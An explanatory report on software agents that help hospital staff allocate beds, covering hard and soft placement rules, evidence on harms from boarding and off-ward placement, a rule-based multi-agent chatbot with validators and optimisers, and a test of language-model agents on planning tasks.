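# Software agents that advise hospital staff on bed allocation: safety, reliability and oversight

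## What is decided when a patient is given a bed?

Bed allocation means deciding which inpatient goes to which hospital bed, and when. A large hospital does this many times a day, for people who come in through the emergency department, people with planned operations, and inpatients whose condition has changed enough to require a different ward. The bed manager makes or authorises the decision. *The Function of Bed Management in Pandemic Times*, a case study from the Covid period, describes the job as reconciling demand for beds with a scarce supply, and notes that the team usually consists of nurses.

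For some years, researchers have been building software agents to help staff allocate beds. An agent here is a program that pursues a goal by gathering information and choosing actions, including sending messages to staff. A bed manager can ask it which beds are free, whether a placement breaks a rule, or where else the patient could go. Some agents can also enter the placement in the hospital's record. Direct evidence about these agents comes from a few prototypes and a handful of staff, so much of the reasoning about their safety has to rely on evidence from other hospital work.

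### From the emergency department to the ward

Suppose a 71-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a fever and a cough, and the doctor decides to admit her. Doctors traditionally make that decision, while nurses largely manage the beds, according to *Effectiveness of clinical criteria in directing patient flow from the emergency department*, a chart review from Queensland. The next steps vary between hospitals. The teaching hospital in Botucatu (HCFMB), in the Brazilian state of São Paulo, sets out its steps in a short protocol, *Admissão do Paciente na Enfermaria Proveniente do Pronto Socorro Referenciado* (2025).

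The emergency doctor requests a bed through the hospital's computer system. The request appears on a screen in the bed office, which Brazilian hospitals call the Núcleo Interno de Regulação (internal regulation unit), and a nurse there looks for a vacant bed. If there is one, the nurse calls the cleaning team to prepare it and grants the request. Otherwise, the request stays open and the office checks again every 15 minutes. Before the move, a nurse or nursing technician from the office visits the patient. The office nurse then gives the ward nurse the patient's name, bed number and clinical details, agrees with them on a time for the move within the next hour, and tells the emergency nurse the time. The protocol does not specify who moves the patient, but in most hospitals a porter or a member of the nursing staff does.

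The emergency doctor requests a bed, the office nurse decides, the cleaners prepare the bed, and nurses in the sending and receiving units arrange the transfer. National guidance supports concentrating authority in the bed office. Carvalho, Cavalcante and colleagues, in *Manual de Implementação*, the Brazilian Health Ministry's manual for bed offices, recommend that the office run around the clock with at least a doctor, a nurse and a social worker on its team. Coren-BA's *Parecer 06 2026* (2026), an opinion from the nursing council of the state of Bahia, quotes the Ministry's expectation that the office will take full control of the hospital's beds, with an operational nurse whose main job is to manage the free ones in real time.

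Much of this process happens outside the computer system, which matters to anyone who wants to add software to it. Nurses in Botucatu talk to each other by telephone and WhatsApp. Under HCFMB's *Transferência Leito a Leito* (2025), the office also writes each request for a move between wards on a paper sheet. It changes the patient's bed in the system only after the receiving nurse reports that the move has happened, so for a while the system still shows the patient in a bed she has already left.

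A bed can also look free but be unusable. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Governance Boundaries for Hospital Bed Management*, point out that staff still have to establish whether the ward can accept the patient, whether the team on duty can cope, and whether the transfer can finish before the situation changes. Their modelling study did not measure how often a listed bed turns out to be unusable, but fieldwork supports their description of the job. The Queensland review cites an ethnography of 40 nurses in a British university hospital, in which the sociologist called bed work "match-making". Bed managers and ward nurses negotiated and, where necessary, rearranged the wards to create a place.

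### The rules, and which of them can bend

The nurse looking for a bed for the woman with the cough cannot choose just any empty one. If the doctor suspects influenza, the woman needs isolation to avoid infecting other patients. The choice also depends on the medical speciality she needs, because the staff of a ward know some diseases better than others, and on whether she is a surgical patient or a clinical one (treated without an operation). Rules on sex and age group protect privacy and keep children off adult wards. The level of care, from an ordinary ward up to intensive care, determines how closely staff can watch her and what equipment is at the bed.

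Some of these rules depend only on the patient and the bed, such as the rule that a patient who needs isolation must have an isolation room. In a shared room, the rules on sex and age group also depend on who has the other bed. An empty double room is open to men and women, but once a man has moved in, the second bed is for men until he leaves. Each placement therefore changes which placements remain possible, so correct advice can become wrong within minutes.

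At Hospital Conceição in Porto Alegre, Brazil, which has 784 beds and a 24-hour emergency department, staff applied such rules by hand. For *A Conversational Agent to Support Hospital Bed Allocation*, Engelmann, Cezar and colleagues (2021) interviewed the operational nurse in charge of beds, who had more than seven years' experience of the work and authorised new admissions, exchanges of beds and the blocking of beds. The hospital's software showed which patients needed a bed and which beds were free, but the rules were in a separate document. Whoever allocated a bed had to look them up or learn them by heart, as this nurse had. Engelmann and colleagues report that allocation errors often occurred because somebody overlooked a rule. They give no count of errors, and their account seems to rest on that one interview, but the rules would be hard to look up or remember on a busy night.

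The interview also showed that staff may relax some rules when Hospital Conceição is overcrowded but may never relax others, such as the rule against placing a patient who needs isolation in an area without it. Rules that staff may relax are soft rules, and the rest are hard rules. Much of the safety of bed software depends on this distinction. An exception is permission from an authorised person to relax a soft rule in a particular case. One soft rule in the Botucatu protocol is that the office sends surgical patients to surgical wards and clinical patients to clinical wards "whenever possible".

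Suppose the hospital has two free beds for the woman with suspected influenza. One is in a shared women's room on a medical ward, which breaks only the isolation rule. The other is in an isolation room on a surgical ward, which breaks only the rule that separates clinical from surgical patients. A bed manager would choose the isolation room and make an exception to the separation rule, which is soft. A program that only counted broken rules would rank the two beds equally. If the shared room had the only free bed, the request would be an infeasible case, meaning that no permitted placement can satisfy it, and the right answer would be to say so. The woman would then have to wait, or staff would have to move another patient to free an isolation room.

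Each hospital decides which rules are hard and which are soft, and the rules also differ between hospitals, so an agent set up with one hospital's rules is not ready for use in another, even in the same city. Hospital São Lucas, also in Porto Alegre, takes private and insured patients as well as public ones, so its staff have to match patients to beds by who pays.

### What a late or a wrong placement does to patients

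The harm from waiting has attracted the most research. Boarding means that a patient whom the hospital has agreed to admit stays in the emergency department because no ward bed is free. Sifnugel, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in older adults boarding in US EDs*, list delirium, medication safety events and death in hospital among the risks associated with boarding in older people. *Scoping review of the effectiveness of 10 high-impact initiatives (HIIs) for recovering urgent and emergency care services* cites an earlier British finding of one extra death for every 82 admitted patients whose move to an inpatient bed is delayed beyond six to eight hours. It also cites an estimate by the Royal College of Emergency Medicine of up to 300 deaths a week in the UK linked to emergency delays.

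That figure is an association, and the findings in the wider literature are much less clear. Altamura, Nurchis and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Department Boarding and Mortality*, pooled 20 studies and grouped death rates by how long patients had boarded. Patients who went straight to a bed had a pooled in-hospital mortality of 10.2%. The rate was 4.4% at the one-hour threshold, 4.8% at four hours, 13.5% at six hours and 20.5% at eight hours. Different studies supplied the figures for different thresholds, and some covered all patients while others covered only the critically ill. The lower rate at one hour is therefore not credible evidence that a short wait reduces the risk of dying. Removing one Indian study lowers the eight-hour figure from 20.5% to 7.9%. Altamura and colleagues state that their results do not show that boarding causes deaths, that risk starts at a given hour, or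 that it rises with each further hour.

Quick and slow bed placements are hard to compare, partly because very sick patients tend to get beds first. *The Association between Emergency Department Length of Stay and In-Hospital Mortality*, which covers 78,478 patients aged 60 and over at a single centre, reports more deaths among those with long boarding times and also among those with very short stays in the emergency department. A short stay often reflects how ill the patient was on arrival, which any comparison needs to account for and the simplest ones do not.

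Katsanevakis, Farag and Norrish (2026), in *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients*, examined 5,937 people over 60 with a broken hip at one large British trauma centre. Only 19% reached the orthopaedic ward within four hours. About 4.8% of that group died within 30 days, compared with about 7.5% of those who took longer (calculated from the published counts). After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses, mobility, mental test score and several other factors, the slower group had 44% higher odds of death, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 95%. This is an association and does not establish the causal effect claimed in the paper's title. The share of patients who reached the ward within four hours also fell from 54.9% in 2015 to 1.9% in 2023, yet 30-day mortality did not rise over those years. Katsanevakis and colleagues suggest that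 other improvements in care may have made up for the delay. Another possibility is that the delay did less harm than the odds ratio implies.

Long waits for a bed probably harm at least some patients, but nobody has established by how much. If a developer shows that an agent saves bed managers 20 minutes per patient, it would therefore be a mistake to use the one-in-82 figure to convert those minutes into lives saved.

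A patient can also get a bed quickly but on the wrong ward. Hospital staff call a patient on another speciality's ward an outlier. Stylianou, Fackrell and Vasilakis (2017), in *Are medical outliers associated with worse patient outcomes?*, count as an outlier any medical patient who spends part of a stay on a non-medical ward. *The Frontline Nurse's Experience of Nursing Outlier Patients* describes the practice as a deliberate way to get the most out of too few beds. *Hospital out-lying through lack of beds and its impact on care and patient outcome*, from 2013, compares 245 outliers with 238 patients on the proper ward. The two groups looked equally ill at the start, but the outliers received less heparin-based protection against blood clots, stayed longer and came back to hospital more often within 28 days. Wang and colleagues cite work by Song and others that also links off-service placement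 to longer stays and more readmissions.

But the findings are mixed. *The relationship between in-hospital location and outcomes of care in patients diagnosed with dementia and/or delirium diagnoses* (2016) reported that outliers waited longer in the emergency department and then had shorter inpatient stays than patients on their home ward, even after statistical adjustment. Their stays may have been shorter because staff prefer to send away patients who look likely to go home soon. All of these results are associations. The missed clot prevention is perhaps the most useful of them for bed allocation, because it suggests that the harm might occur when a ward team leaves out a routine measure for a patient unlike those it usually treats.

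The evidence on the other errors is mostly reasoning and testimony, with few counts. According to the Ministry's manual, a patient who needs intensive care but goes to an ordinary ward bed will have treatment delayed and face additional risk until somebody corrects the mistake. Failing to isolate a patient who needs it exposes room-mates to infection, but the outlier and boarding studies do not count infections caught this way. At Botucatu, the bed office approves moves between beds on only three grounds, one of which is a patient's new need for contact or respiratory precautions. In the Hospital Conceição account, patients given the wrong bed had to wait for a new allocation and were moved needlessly. Each correction also requires staff to repeat the cleaning, handover and transport.

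Hospital staff often have to choose between making a patient wait for the right bed and giving them one on the wrong ward. When an overcrowded hospital relaxes a soft rule, a patient leaves the emergency department sooner but becomes an outlier. Software will favour waiting if it is designed around the rules alone, and the wrong ward if it is designed only to shorten the queue.

### What an agent may do about it

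Bed software comes in two main designs. One is the rule-based dialogue system, in which programmers write out the bed rules and the permitted steps of the conversation, though the part that recognises what a user is asking for may have learned from examples. Many such systems are multi-agent systems, in which several agents with separate tasks exchange messages; one agent might talk to staff while another checks the rules. *Healthcare decision support tool* (Zoghlami, Glaa and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early one that refers patients according to bed availability. *MAIDS* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2023) used the approach for a chatbot in Porto Alegre whose agents can challenge each other's claims and must give reasons when challenged.

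The other design starts with a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and responds to ordinary language with text, plans or commands. It becomes a language-model agent when it is connected to tools that let it read or change the bed record. The hospital can put its rules in the model's instructions, but the model still predicts its answer from its training and those instructions, and nothing in the model guarantees that the answer follows the rules.

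With either design, an agent may do five things for the bed manager. The table uses the woman with suspected influenza as the example.

| Function | What the agent does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Lists the free isolation rooms | The record is out of date and one of the rooms has a patient in it |
| Check | Compares the room the bed manager has picked with the rules | It passes a forbidden placement, or objects to a permitted one |
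| Suggest | Proposes a room | The room is permitted, but another patient needs it more |
| Explain | Gives reasons for its verdict or its suggestion | The reasons sound right but did not produce the answer |
| Carry out | Enters the placement in the record and calls the cleaners | A wrong placement takes effect before anyone has looked at it |

If an agent only reports, checks, suggests or explains, its mistake affects the patient only if a member of staff believes it. That person may catch the mistake because they know that the isolation room on the third floor has a broken door, or because they have just seen the patient.

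Once the agent writes to the record, the chance to catch a mistake shrinks, because other people begin to work from the entry. In a process like Botucatu's, the cleaners go to the room, the ward nurse prepares for an arrival, the emergency nurse gets the patient ready, and the next patient who needed that room stays in the queue. None of them has a reason to recheck the assignment. A bed manager can correct the entry in seconds, but if the woman has already spent an hour in a shared room, the correction won't undo her neighbours' exposure. An agent that acts alone can also apply the same misread rule to every request that night, whereas a tired nurse would more likely make scattered mistakes.

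A request for confirmation keeps a person involved in the allocation, but that person may only have to answer yes. In the prototype that Engelmann and colleagues described in 2021, the chatbot reports whether the placement is valid and asks the user to confirm it. If the user answers yes, the chatbot itself starts the routine that completes the allocation, even if it has just reported that the placement breaks a rule. The trial used a simulated hospital and fictitious patients.

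## How does a rule-based dialogue system advise on beds?

A research group in Porto Alegre built the 2021 prototype and later developed it into MAIDS (Multi-Agent Intentional Dialogue System). In the prototype, a user picked a patient and a bed on a web page that imitated a hospital's bed system, then asked a chatbot whether the placement was valid. A single agent ran the check and wrote the reply. MAIDS divides the work among several agents and lets staff dispute an answer. The fullest account is the lead developer's doctoral thesis, *Intentional dialogues in multi-agent systems based on ontologies and argumentation* (Engelmann, 2022). It includes the rules, some of the formulas and the logs of two trials with hospital staff, so readers can compare the design with what the programs did.

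### From a typed request to an answer

In one of those trials, which used real data from Hospital São Lucas, a user asked the chatbot to put patient 2044429 in bed 3132. The sentence went first to Dialogflow, a Google service for building chatbots. Dialogflow sorts each sentence into one of a set of intents (things a user may want to do) and picks out the details the intent needs. Here, the intent was to allocate a patient, and the details were the patient and bed numbers. Only this recognition step is learned, and everything after it follows rules and plans that programmers wrote.

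A connecting program called Dial4JaCa then passes the intent and its details to the agents, which run on the JaCaMo platform. It adds the request to the beliefs, or stored facts, of any agent watching for requests. Reasoning about beds can take longer than Dialogflow is set to wait, so Dial4JaCa can extend the wait up to three times in a row without the user noticing.

Each user has a communication agent, which passes that user's requests to the assistant agent. The assistant coordinates the other agents. It can use a database agent to read and update the hospital's record, and an ontology agent to work out whether a bed suits a patient. A validator agent checks the placements that a user proposes, and an optimiser agent looks for better ones. In one exchange about patient 2044429, the assistant replied that it first had to check whether the bed was suitable. Once the user agreed, it sent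 the question to the ontology agent.

An ontology is a formal description of the things in some field and the relations between them. The published bed ontology covers 95 kinds of thing, including patients, rooms and restrictions, and has 40 if-then rules. One rule makes a bed unsuitable if its level of care differs from the patient's. Other rules assign a level of care to a bed based on the patients in the room. In Engelmann's example, Patient1 needs semi-intensive care and is in bed 101a, so the rules classify 101a as a semi-intensive bed and room 101 as a semi-intensive room. The empty bed 101b in that room then also counts as semi-intensive, which makes it unsuitable for Patient2, who needs minimal care.

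The ontology agent receives the verdict with the steps of this reasoning and turns the steps into an argument. The communication agent then fills the names into a text template written for that kind of argument. When the user in the trial asked why bed 3132 was unsuitable, the chatbot answered that the patient's coverage was for a ward and the bed was in general adult intensive care. The explanation may rest on a wrong fact, but it describes the reasoning that produced the verdict rather than a justification invented afterwards.

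The ontology has separate rules for "suitable" and "unsuitable", and in the trial the agent tried to prove that a bed was suitable before trying to prove that it was unsuitable. Neither proof works for some beds, such as those in an empty double room that nobody has assigned to men or women, because there is no assigned sex to compare with the patient's. A chatbot would be wrong to conclude that such a bed is suitable because it cannot be proved unsuitable, or the reverse.

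### Checking a proposed placement

The ontology agent answers questions about one patient and one bed. Both systems check a whole set of placements with a validator, a program that tests each step of a proposed placement against explicit rules. The developers wrote these rules in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal notation that describes actions by their preconditions, which must be true before an action can happen, and their effects, which become true afterwards.

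The validator reads three files. The domain file defines the possible actions. The problem file lists the patients, the beds and the goal, which might be that every patient has a bed. The plan file contains the placements that the user proposes. A simplified placement action, which illustrates the notation and is not copied from the prototype, looks like this:

```
(:action place
  :parameters (?p - patient ?b - bed ?ps ?bs - sex)
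  :precondition (and (waiting ?p) (free ?b)
                     (patient-sex ?p ?ps)
                     (bed-sex ?b ?bs) (= ?ps ?bs))
  :effect (and (placed ?p) (occupied ?b) (in ?p ?b)
               (not (waiting ?p)) (not (free ?b))))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are blanks for a particular patient, bed and so on. The preconditions are that the patient is waiting, the bed is free, and the patient's sex matches the bed's. The effects are that the patient now has this bed and the bed is no longer free. If the plan later puts a second patient in the same bed, the precondition "free" fails and the validator rejects that step. A rule about isolation or speciality becomes another precondition. The plan passes only if every step passes and the goal is true at the end.

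Engelmann includes a sample validator report on a plan with ten placements. For each placement, the report lists three new facts: the patient has a place, the bed is occupied, and this patient is in this bed. None of these facts changes who may use the other beds in the room. Engelmann says the order of placements does not matter in a hospital because they are independent of each other, but that is true only if the problem file already specifies which rooms are for men and which are for women. Otherwise, placing a man in an empty double room rules out women for the second bed, and the action would need another effect to record this.

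The group first used an existing validator called VAL, which stops at the first broken rule, so the chatbot could report only one problem even when a placement had several. The group replaced VAL with its own validator, written in Java, which lists every problem. Engelmann also gives better performance as a reason for the change.

A full list of broken rules saves staff from correcting one error only to run into the next, and it also matters for safety. Suppose the bed manager proposes a shared room on a surgical ward for the woman with suspected influenza. The placement breaks both the soft rule that separates clinical from surgical patients and the hard rule on isolation. If VAL stopped at the first broken rule and checked the soft one first, the chatbot would report only that one. The bed manager, who is entitled to relax the soft rule, could reasonably tell the chatbot to go ahead without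 learning that the placement also breaks the isolation rule.

The new validator does not check its input files for errors. The group accepted this limitation because other software generates the files, but a fault in that software carries through to the verdict.

### Finding a better placement

Staff who tried an early version wanted the chatbot to suggest beds as well as check them, so the group added an optimiser. An optimiser searches for the best placement under a stated objective and stated rules. This one uses linear programming, in which the rules are inequalities that any acceptable answer has to satisfy. Engelmann prints three kinds of inequality. The simplest keeps patients with a particular characteristic out of a room:

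$$Q112[p] - |gender[p] - 2| \le 0$$

$Q112[p]$ is 1 if patient $p$ is in room 112 and 0 if not. For a patient whose sex has the code 2, the second term is zero, so $Q112[p]$ has to be 0 and the patient cannot have the room. For anyone else, the second term is at least 1, so the inequality holds whether or not they are in the room.

The same form works for isolation. Take three patients who are waiting for a bed. Ana needs isolation, while Bruno and Clara do not. There is a free isolation bed, a free standard bed in a room of its own, and another standard bed that is dirty. If $iso[p]$ is 1 for a patient who needs isolation and 0 for the others, the rule for the standard bed $S$ is

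$$x_{p,S} - |iso[p] - 1| \le 0$$

where $x_{p,S}$ is 1 if patient $p$ gets the bed. For Ana this gives $x_{Ana,S} \le 0$, so she cannot have it. For Bruno and Clara it gives $x_{p,S} \le 1$, which rules nothing out. The remaining conditions are the standard textbook ones and do not come from the thesis: each patient gets at most one bed, each bed gets at most one patient, nobody gets the dirty bed, and the objective is to place as many patients as possible.

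There are two usable beds, so nobody can place all three patients now. Two patients can have a bed, in four different ways:

| Isolation bed | Standard bed | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Bruno | Clara |
| Ana | Clara | Bruno |
| Bruno | Clara | Ana |
| Clara | Bruno | Ana |

Suppose Bruno's request comes in first and the bed manager gives him the isolation bed because it is free. No rule forbids this, and a validator that checks only his placement will pass it. But Ana now has no permitted bed, even though the standard bed is empty, and she will still have none when the dirty bed has been cleaned. To place her, staff would have to move Bruno and clean the isolation bed. If Ana had been given the isolation bed first, all three patients could have had a bed as soon as the dirty one was clean.

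An optimiser has the advantage that it processes the three requests together instead of one at a time, but this alone doesn't protect Ana. All four rows of the table place two patients, so an optimiser that only counts placements would score the rows equally and might suggest any of them. Somebody has to build Ana's need into the objective, and in doing so they decide who gets priority.

The inequalities themselves can also go wrong. To reserve room 112 for patients with the code 2, the thesis uses

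$$2 \times Q112[p] + |gender[p] - 2|/2 \le 2$$

This constraint works for sex, which has codes 1 and 2. A patient of the wrong sex in the room brings the left side to 2.5, which is over the limit, and a patient in another room never brings it above 0.5. The 2021 prototype used the same kind of constraint to reserve rooms for specialities, but a hospital has many specialities, so their codes can be further apart. If a patient whose speciality has code 7 is in a different room, the left side is $0 + 5/2 = 2.5$. The patient then breaks the rule for a room they are not in, and the optimiser would find no possible allocation for anyone. The optimiser did produce allocations in the trials, so its codes may have been close enough together to avoid this. But the mistake is easy to make, and a bed manager could not detect it from the chatbot's reply.

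The optimiser can run with a time limit, after which it returns the best answer it has found so far. This is sensible on a busy ward, but "no suggestion" could then mean either that the case is infeasible or that the program ran out of time. Staff would want to know which, because an infeasible case requires them to free a bed or make an exception, whereas after a timeout they could let the program run for longer.

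### The argument over Patient8

Engelmann and colleagues demonstrate MAIDS with a long conversation about a bed for a woman called Patient8. The conversation is a worked example, not a record of real events on a ward. The two people in it are the operator, who enters allocations, and a nurse, who must approve any exceptions. The agents and the people use the same few types of message.

The operator opens with a *question*, asking whether there is a free surgical bed for a woman. A *question* can ask for information, as here, or for the reasons behind an earlier claim. The assistant passes it to the database agent, which replies with an *assert*, claiming that bed 203b is free and fits the description. Whoever makes an *assert* takes on the duty of defending it. The operator then tells the nurse that Patient8 is going to 203b, and the nurse says Patient8 can't go there. The operator responds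 with a *challenge*, which obliges whoever made a claim to support it. The nurse answers with *justify*, which supplies the supporting facts and rules. Bed 203b is in a room with many beds, and Patient8 needs the smallest room with the fewest occupied beds.

MAIDS keeps a shared record of what each participant has claimed, accepted or given as a reason. Its agents assert only what they have an acceptable argument for, and they accept a claim only if they have no acceptable argument against it. The nurse's requirement about room size goes into this record. The ontology's 40 rules do not include it, so the system would not have had this information without the nurse.

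The operator next proposes the bed that Patient6 left the day before. The database agent identifies it as 202b, and the ontology agent reports that it is unsuitable. The operator challenges this and learns that Patient8 is an adult while 202b is a bed for adolescents. The operator challenges that too and learns that 202b counts as an adolescent bed only because an adolescent, Patient5, is in the other bed in the room. The nurse now knows what the rule protects in this case and makes an exception, allowing Patient8 and Patient5 to share the room as long as they are of the same sex and need the same type of care.

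The assistant checks again and finds that 202b is still unsuitable, because Patient8 needs intensive care and 202b is for minimal care. This was already true when the operator first asked why the bed was unsuitable, but the ontology agent gave only one sufficient reason, the age group. The nurse therefore made an exception for a bed that was unsuitable anyway. VAL had the same weakness. A system can list every broken rule when it validates a plan and still give only one reason at a time when someone asks "why not?"

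Nobody in the conversation checks whether 203b suits Patient8's level of care either. The assistant had no patient to check the bed against, because the operator's opening question described a bed without naming a patient. 203b might therefore have been the wrong bed, even though it was free and surgical.

Everyone accepts that bed 202b is unsuitable, and the assistant offers to look for another. The optimiser finds none that meets the nurse's requirement about the room. The assistant then asks whether it may use the exception the nurse made earlier, and the nurse agrees. With the exception added, the optimiser suggests bed 201a. The operator books it for Patient8, who will leave the operating room between 19:00 and 20:30.

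The assistant was right to ask before using the exception. The nurse was talking about Patient8 and Patient5 sharing one particular room, but the formal version of the exception does not specify a bed, so it can make any bed suitable for Patient8 if the sex and the type of care match. Asking gave the nurse a chance to object before anyone applied the exception to other rooms. The request could have been clearer, though, because the assistant asked only whether it could use "the exception" and did not explain that it meant to apply it to other rooms. When it suggested 201a, it mentioned the exception but not who else was in the room, which the nurse would need to know to judge whether the exception made sense there.

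### When the user says yes anyway

In the 2021 prototype, a user could complete a placement that broke the rules just by answering "yes". The log of a later trial at São Lucas, which used fictitious patients, shows such a placement being completed.

The specialist in that trial asked for an optimised allocation. The chatbot proposed beds for six patients and said it had found none suitable for Vitor Almeida and Daniel Souza. Later the specialist proposed bed 301b for Vitor Almeida. The validator found two broken rules, because the bed was not for acute referrals or for his speciality, gastroenterology. The chatbot reported both and asked whether to confirm the placement anyway or suggest an optimised one. The specialist asked for the suggestion, but there wasn't one. Two more attempts at validation failed because the chatbot had not received the plan. On the next attempt the chatbot reported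 the same two broken rules, the specialist confirmed the placement, and the database agent carried it out. The chatbot replied that it had allocated the patients as requested.

The developers intended users to be able to override a failed check. Engelmann lists the replies a user can give after one, including allocating every patient despite the failures, on the grounds that the user knows which rules the plan is breaking. That may well have been the right decision for Vitor Almeida, since hospitals often treat speciality as a soft rule and the optimiser had found nothing better. But nothing in the published design makes the option depend on which rule is broken, so the same "yes" would apparently put the woman with influenza in a shared room.

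The version in the trial with real data was stricter. After the chatbot had explained why bed 3132 was unsuitable for patient 2044429, the user asked it to allocate the bed anyway. It refused because the user was not authorised to do that, and suggested asking the manager for an exception. A second user, in the role of the nurse, registered one. The chatbot then accepted the bed as suitable and, when the first user asked why, replied that the manager had made an exception. This is an improvement because one person can no longer override a rule by repeating the request, and the reason for the override is on record.

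But the exception was very broad. The log records the patient and the bed, but not the rule that the nurse was relaxing. Afterwards, the ontology agent found the bed suitable because of the exception alone. If patient 2044429 had also needed isolation, the nurse's exception for insurance coverage would probably have overridden the isolation rule too. The exception for Patient8 was better in this respect, because it kept the conditions on sex and type of care. Registering an exception also did not reserve the bed. When the user asked for a free bed for a woman later in the same session, the chatbot offered bed 3132.

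### What written rules can and cannot guarantee

Explicit rules guarantee that the validator will catch every placement that breaks a rule, however busy the night is, provided the rule is in the file, the facts are right and the software works. The same question about the same facts always gets the same answer. Staff can also read, test and correct each rule, and a correction applies to every later request.

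This advice depends on the system having the relevant rules. Staff who tried MAIDS at São Lucas reported that it lacked rules on infection, health plans and information from the unit requesting the bed. The chatbot derived its explanations correctly from the rules it had, but Engelmann and colleagues found that these explanations sometimes did not match the hospital's real reasons.

More worryingly, the 40 published rules don't consider isolation when judging whether a bed is suitable. A bed counts as suitable if it matches the patient's sex, age group, speciality and level of care, and as unsuitable if it differs on any of these. By these rules, a bed in a shared women's room on a medical ward is suitable for the woman with influenza. The ontology uses information about isolation only to classify a bed and its room as isolation once a patient who needs isolation occupies the bed. Putting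 her in the shared room would therefore make it look like an isolation room in the ontology. The two trials used smaller sets, of 5 and 12 rules, so staff may never have met this problem.

Other parts of the system might still have caught the mistake. In the 2021 prototype, the optimiser's rules kept patients who need isolation out of ordinary rooms. But the bed rules so exist in three forms, as PDDL preconditions, ontology rules and inequalities. A hospital that changes a rule has to change it in all three, or the optimiser may exclude a bed that the ontology agent allows.

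A correct rule can also produce wrong advice if the data is wrong. Bed 101b was semi-intensive only because Patient1 was in the next bed. If Patient1 has left but nobody has updated the record, the chatbot will reject 101b and give a clear, logical explanation that is out of date. But the explanation names Patient1, so a nurse who saw him leave can spot the error.

The software can also fail after its rules have worked correctly. When the specialist in the São Lucas trial confirmed the optimised allocation for six patients, the optimiser agent reported an error to the assistant. The assistant had no plan for error messages, and the log contains no reply to the user. The next time the optimiser ran, it dealt only with the two patients it had previously left out, so the six placements may have gone through despite the error. A runtime monitor (a program that checks the messages between agents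 and reports any that break a specified order or condition) might detect a missing reply, but it would not show which patients now had a bed.

Finally, MAIDS stores beliefs about what its users want and think, and these can be wrong. When the operator opened by asking about a surgical bed, the assistant inferred that the operator wanted to put a patient in one. That was a good guess, but someone who only needed the number of free beds for a report might ask the same thing. Engelmann and colleagues acknowledge that such beliefs are especially likely to be wrong or incomplete, partly because people change their minds without telling the system. They designed a type of side conversation in which agents can argue about what somebody believes or wants, but the bed system does not use it yet, so the user has to notice and correct wrong guesses.

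## Can a language model keep to bed rules by itself?

The group in Porto Alegre wrote its bed rules in PDDL. A hospital that uses a language model can describe its rules in ordinary language. This is far less work, and the model's answers will usually read well, but they may break the rules.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a language model can keep to bed rules by itself. It covers four language models and 50 planning tasks in five domains, one of which is a small hospital. The others are stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms with a two-handed robot, delivering parcels by lorry and plane, and assigning internet traffic to servers. The models solved fewer of the hospital tasks than the headline figures suggest, because those figures pool all five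 domains.

### Six actions and a hidden check

Each task is written as a PDDL model and as a plain English description, which GPT-5 generated from the PDDL and the researchers checked by hand. The language model receives only the description and replies with actions. VAL, the validator that the Porto Alegre group used at first, then checks the actions against the PDDL, so an answer that breaks a rule fails even if it is well argued.

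The hospital has six actions:

| Action | Allowed if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | The patient is waiting, and the bed is free, clean, not blocked and on the right ward. A patient who needs isolation must get an isolation bed | The patient is in the bed |
| Transfer | The patient is in the old bed, and the new bed meets the same conditions as for admission | The patient is in the new bed, and the old one is dirty |
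| Discharge | The patient is in that bed | The patient has left, and the bed is dirty |
| Clean | The bed is dirty and not blocked | The bed is free |
| Block | The bed is free | Nobody can use the bed |
| Unblock | The bed is blocked | The bed is free again |

Real hospitals have more rules than the simulated one, which ignores patients' sex and age group. Every rule in the simulation is a hard constraint, so nobody can make an exception.

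The researchers tested the models in two ways. In the offline test, the model read the description and wrote a whole plan or declared that the task had no solution. In the online test, the model acted as an agent, taking one action at a time. It had seven tools for looking up information, including one that showed the current state of the beds, and one tool for acting. If it tried an action that the rules forbade, the attempt ended at once as a failure, because such an action would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible in a working system. An assistant that drafts the night's placements for a bed manager to approve resembles the offline test, while one that writes to the bed record as it goes resembles the online test.

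Working online should be no harder than working offline. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an agent could look up the rules and the starting state in four calls, work out a complete plan as in the offline test, and then carry it out. Every successful offline plan they observed would have fitted within the call limit. So if a model does worse online, the reason is not that the task is harder.

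### Where the illegal step comes in

The paper prints one hospital task in full. In it, two patients are waiting, two beds on the correct ward are free, and the solution is to admit each patient to the bed named in the goal. The harder tasks need up to 11 actions. An invented task that follows the same rules shows more clearly what can go wrong.

Take Ana and Bruno again. Bruno doesn't need isolation but is in the isolation bed. Ana needs isolation and is waiting. A standard bed on the same ward is free. The goal is to have Ana in the isolation bed and Bruno in the standard one. The shortest plan has three steps:

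1. Transfer Bruno to the standard bed.
2. Clean the isolation bed.
3. Admit Ana to the isolation bed.

The rules forbid admitting Ana to the isolation bed straight after Bruno moves out, because his transfer leaves it dirty and a dirty bed doesn't count as free. The bed has to be cleaned between the two moves, and that step is easy to leave out.

Offline, VAL rejects this plan, so Bruno never moves. Online, Bruno has already moved by the time the agent tries to admit Ana. The tool's reply confirms the transfer but doesn't include the state of the bed he left. An agent that looked up the beds at this point would find the isolation bed dirty, but one that forgot this effect of the transfer and went straight to the admission would fail.

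Across all five domains, the agents queried the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. In 58% of the attempts in which they acted, they never queried it. Infrequent querying doesn't explain why the models did worse online, since they couldn't query anything in the offline tests either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think a more likely cause is that the agents committed to one action after another before they had a complete plan.

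In the simulated hospital, only the agent's actions change the state, so an agent that kept perfect track of them would never need to query it. On a real ward, other people change the state of the beds all the time, so even an agent that reasoned flawlessly would need to query it.

### How often the models succeeded

The four models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite from Google. Each model attempted all 50 tasks offline with six prompt styles and online with three agent designs, for a total of 1,200 offline and 600 online attempts. Each domain has eight tasks with a solution and two without. The table shows the hospital results next to those for all five domains.

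| | Hospital only | All five domains |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks solved offline, average | 27.6% | 38.0% |
| Solvable tasks solved offline, best combination | 50% | 77.5% |
| Solvable tasks solved online, average | 11.5% | 21.0% |
| Solvable tasks solved online, best combination | 25% | 40% |
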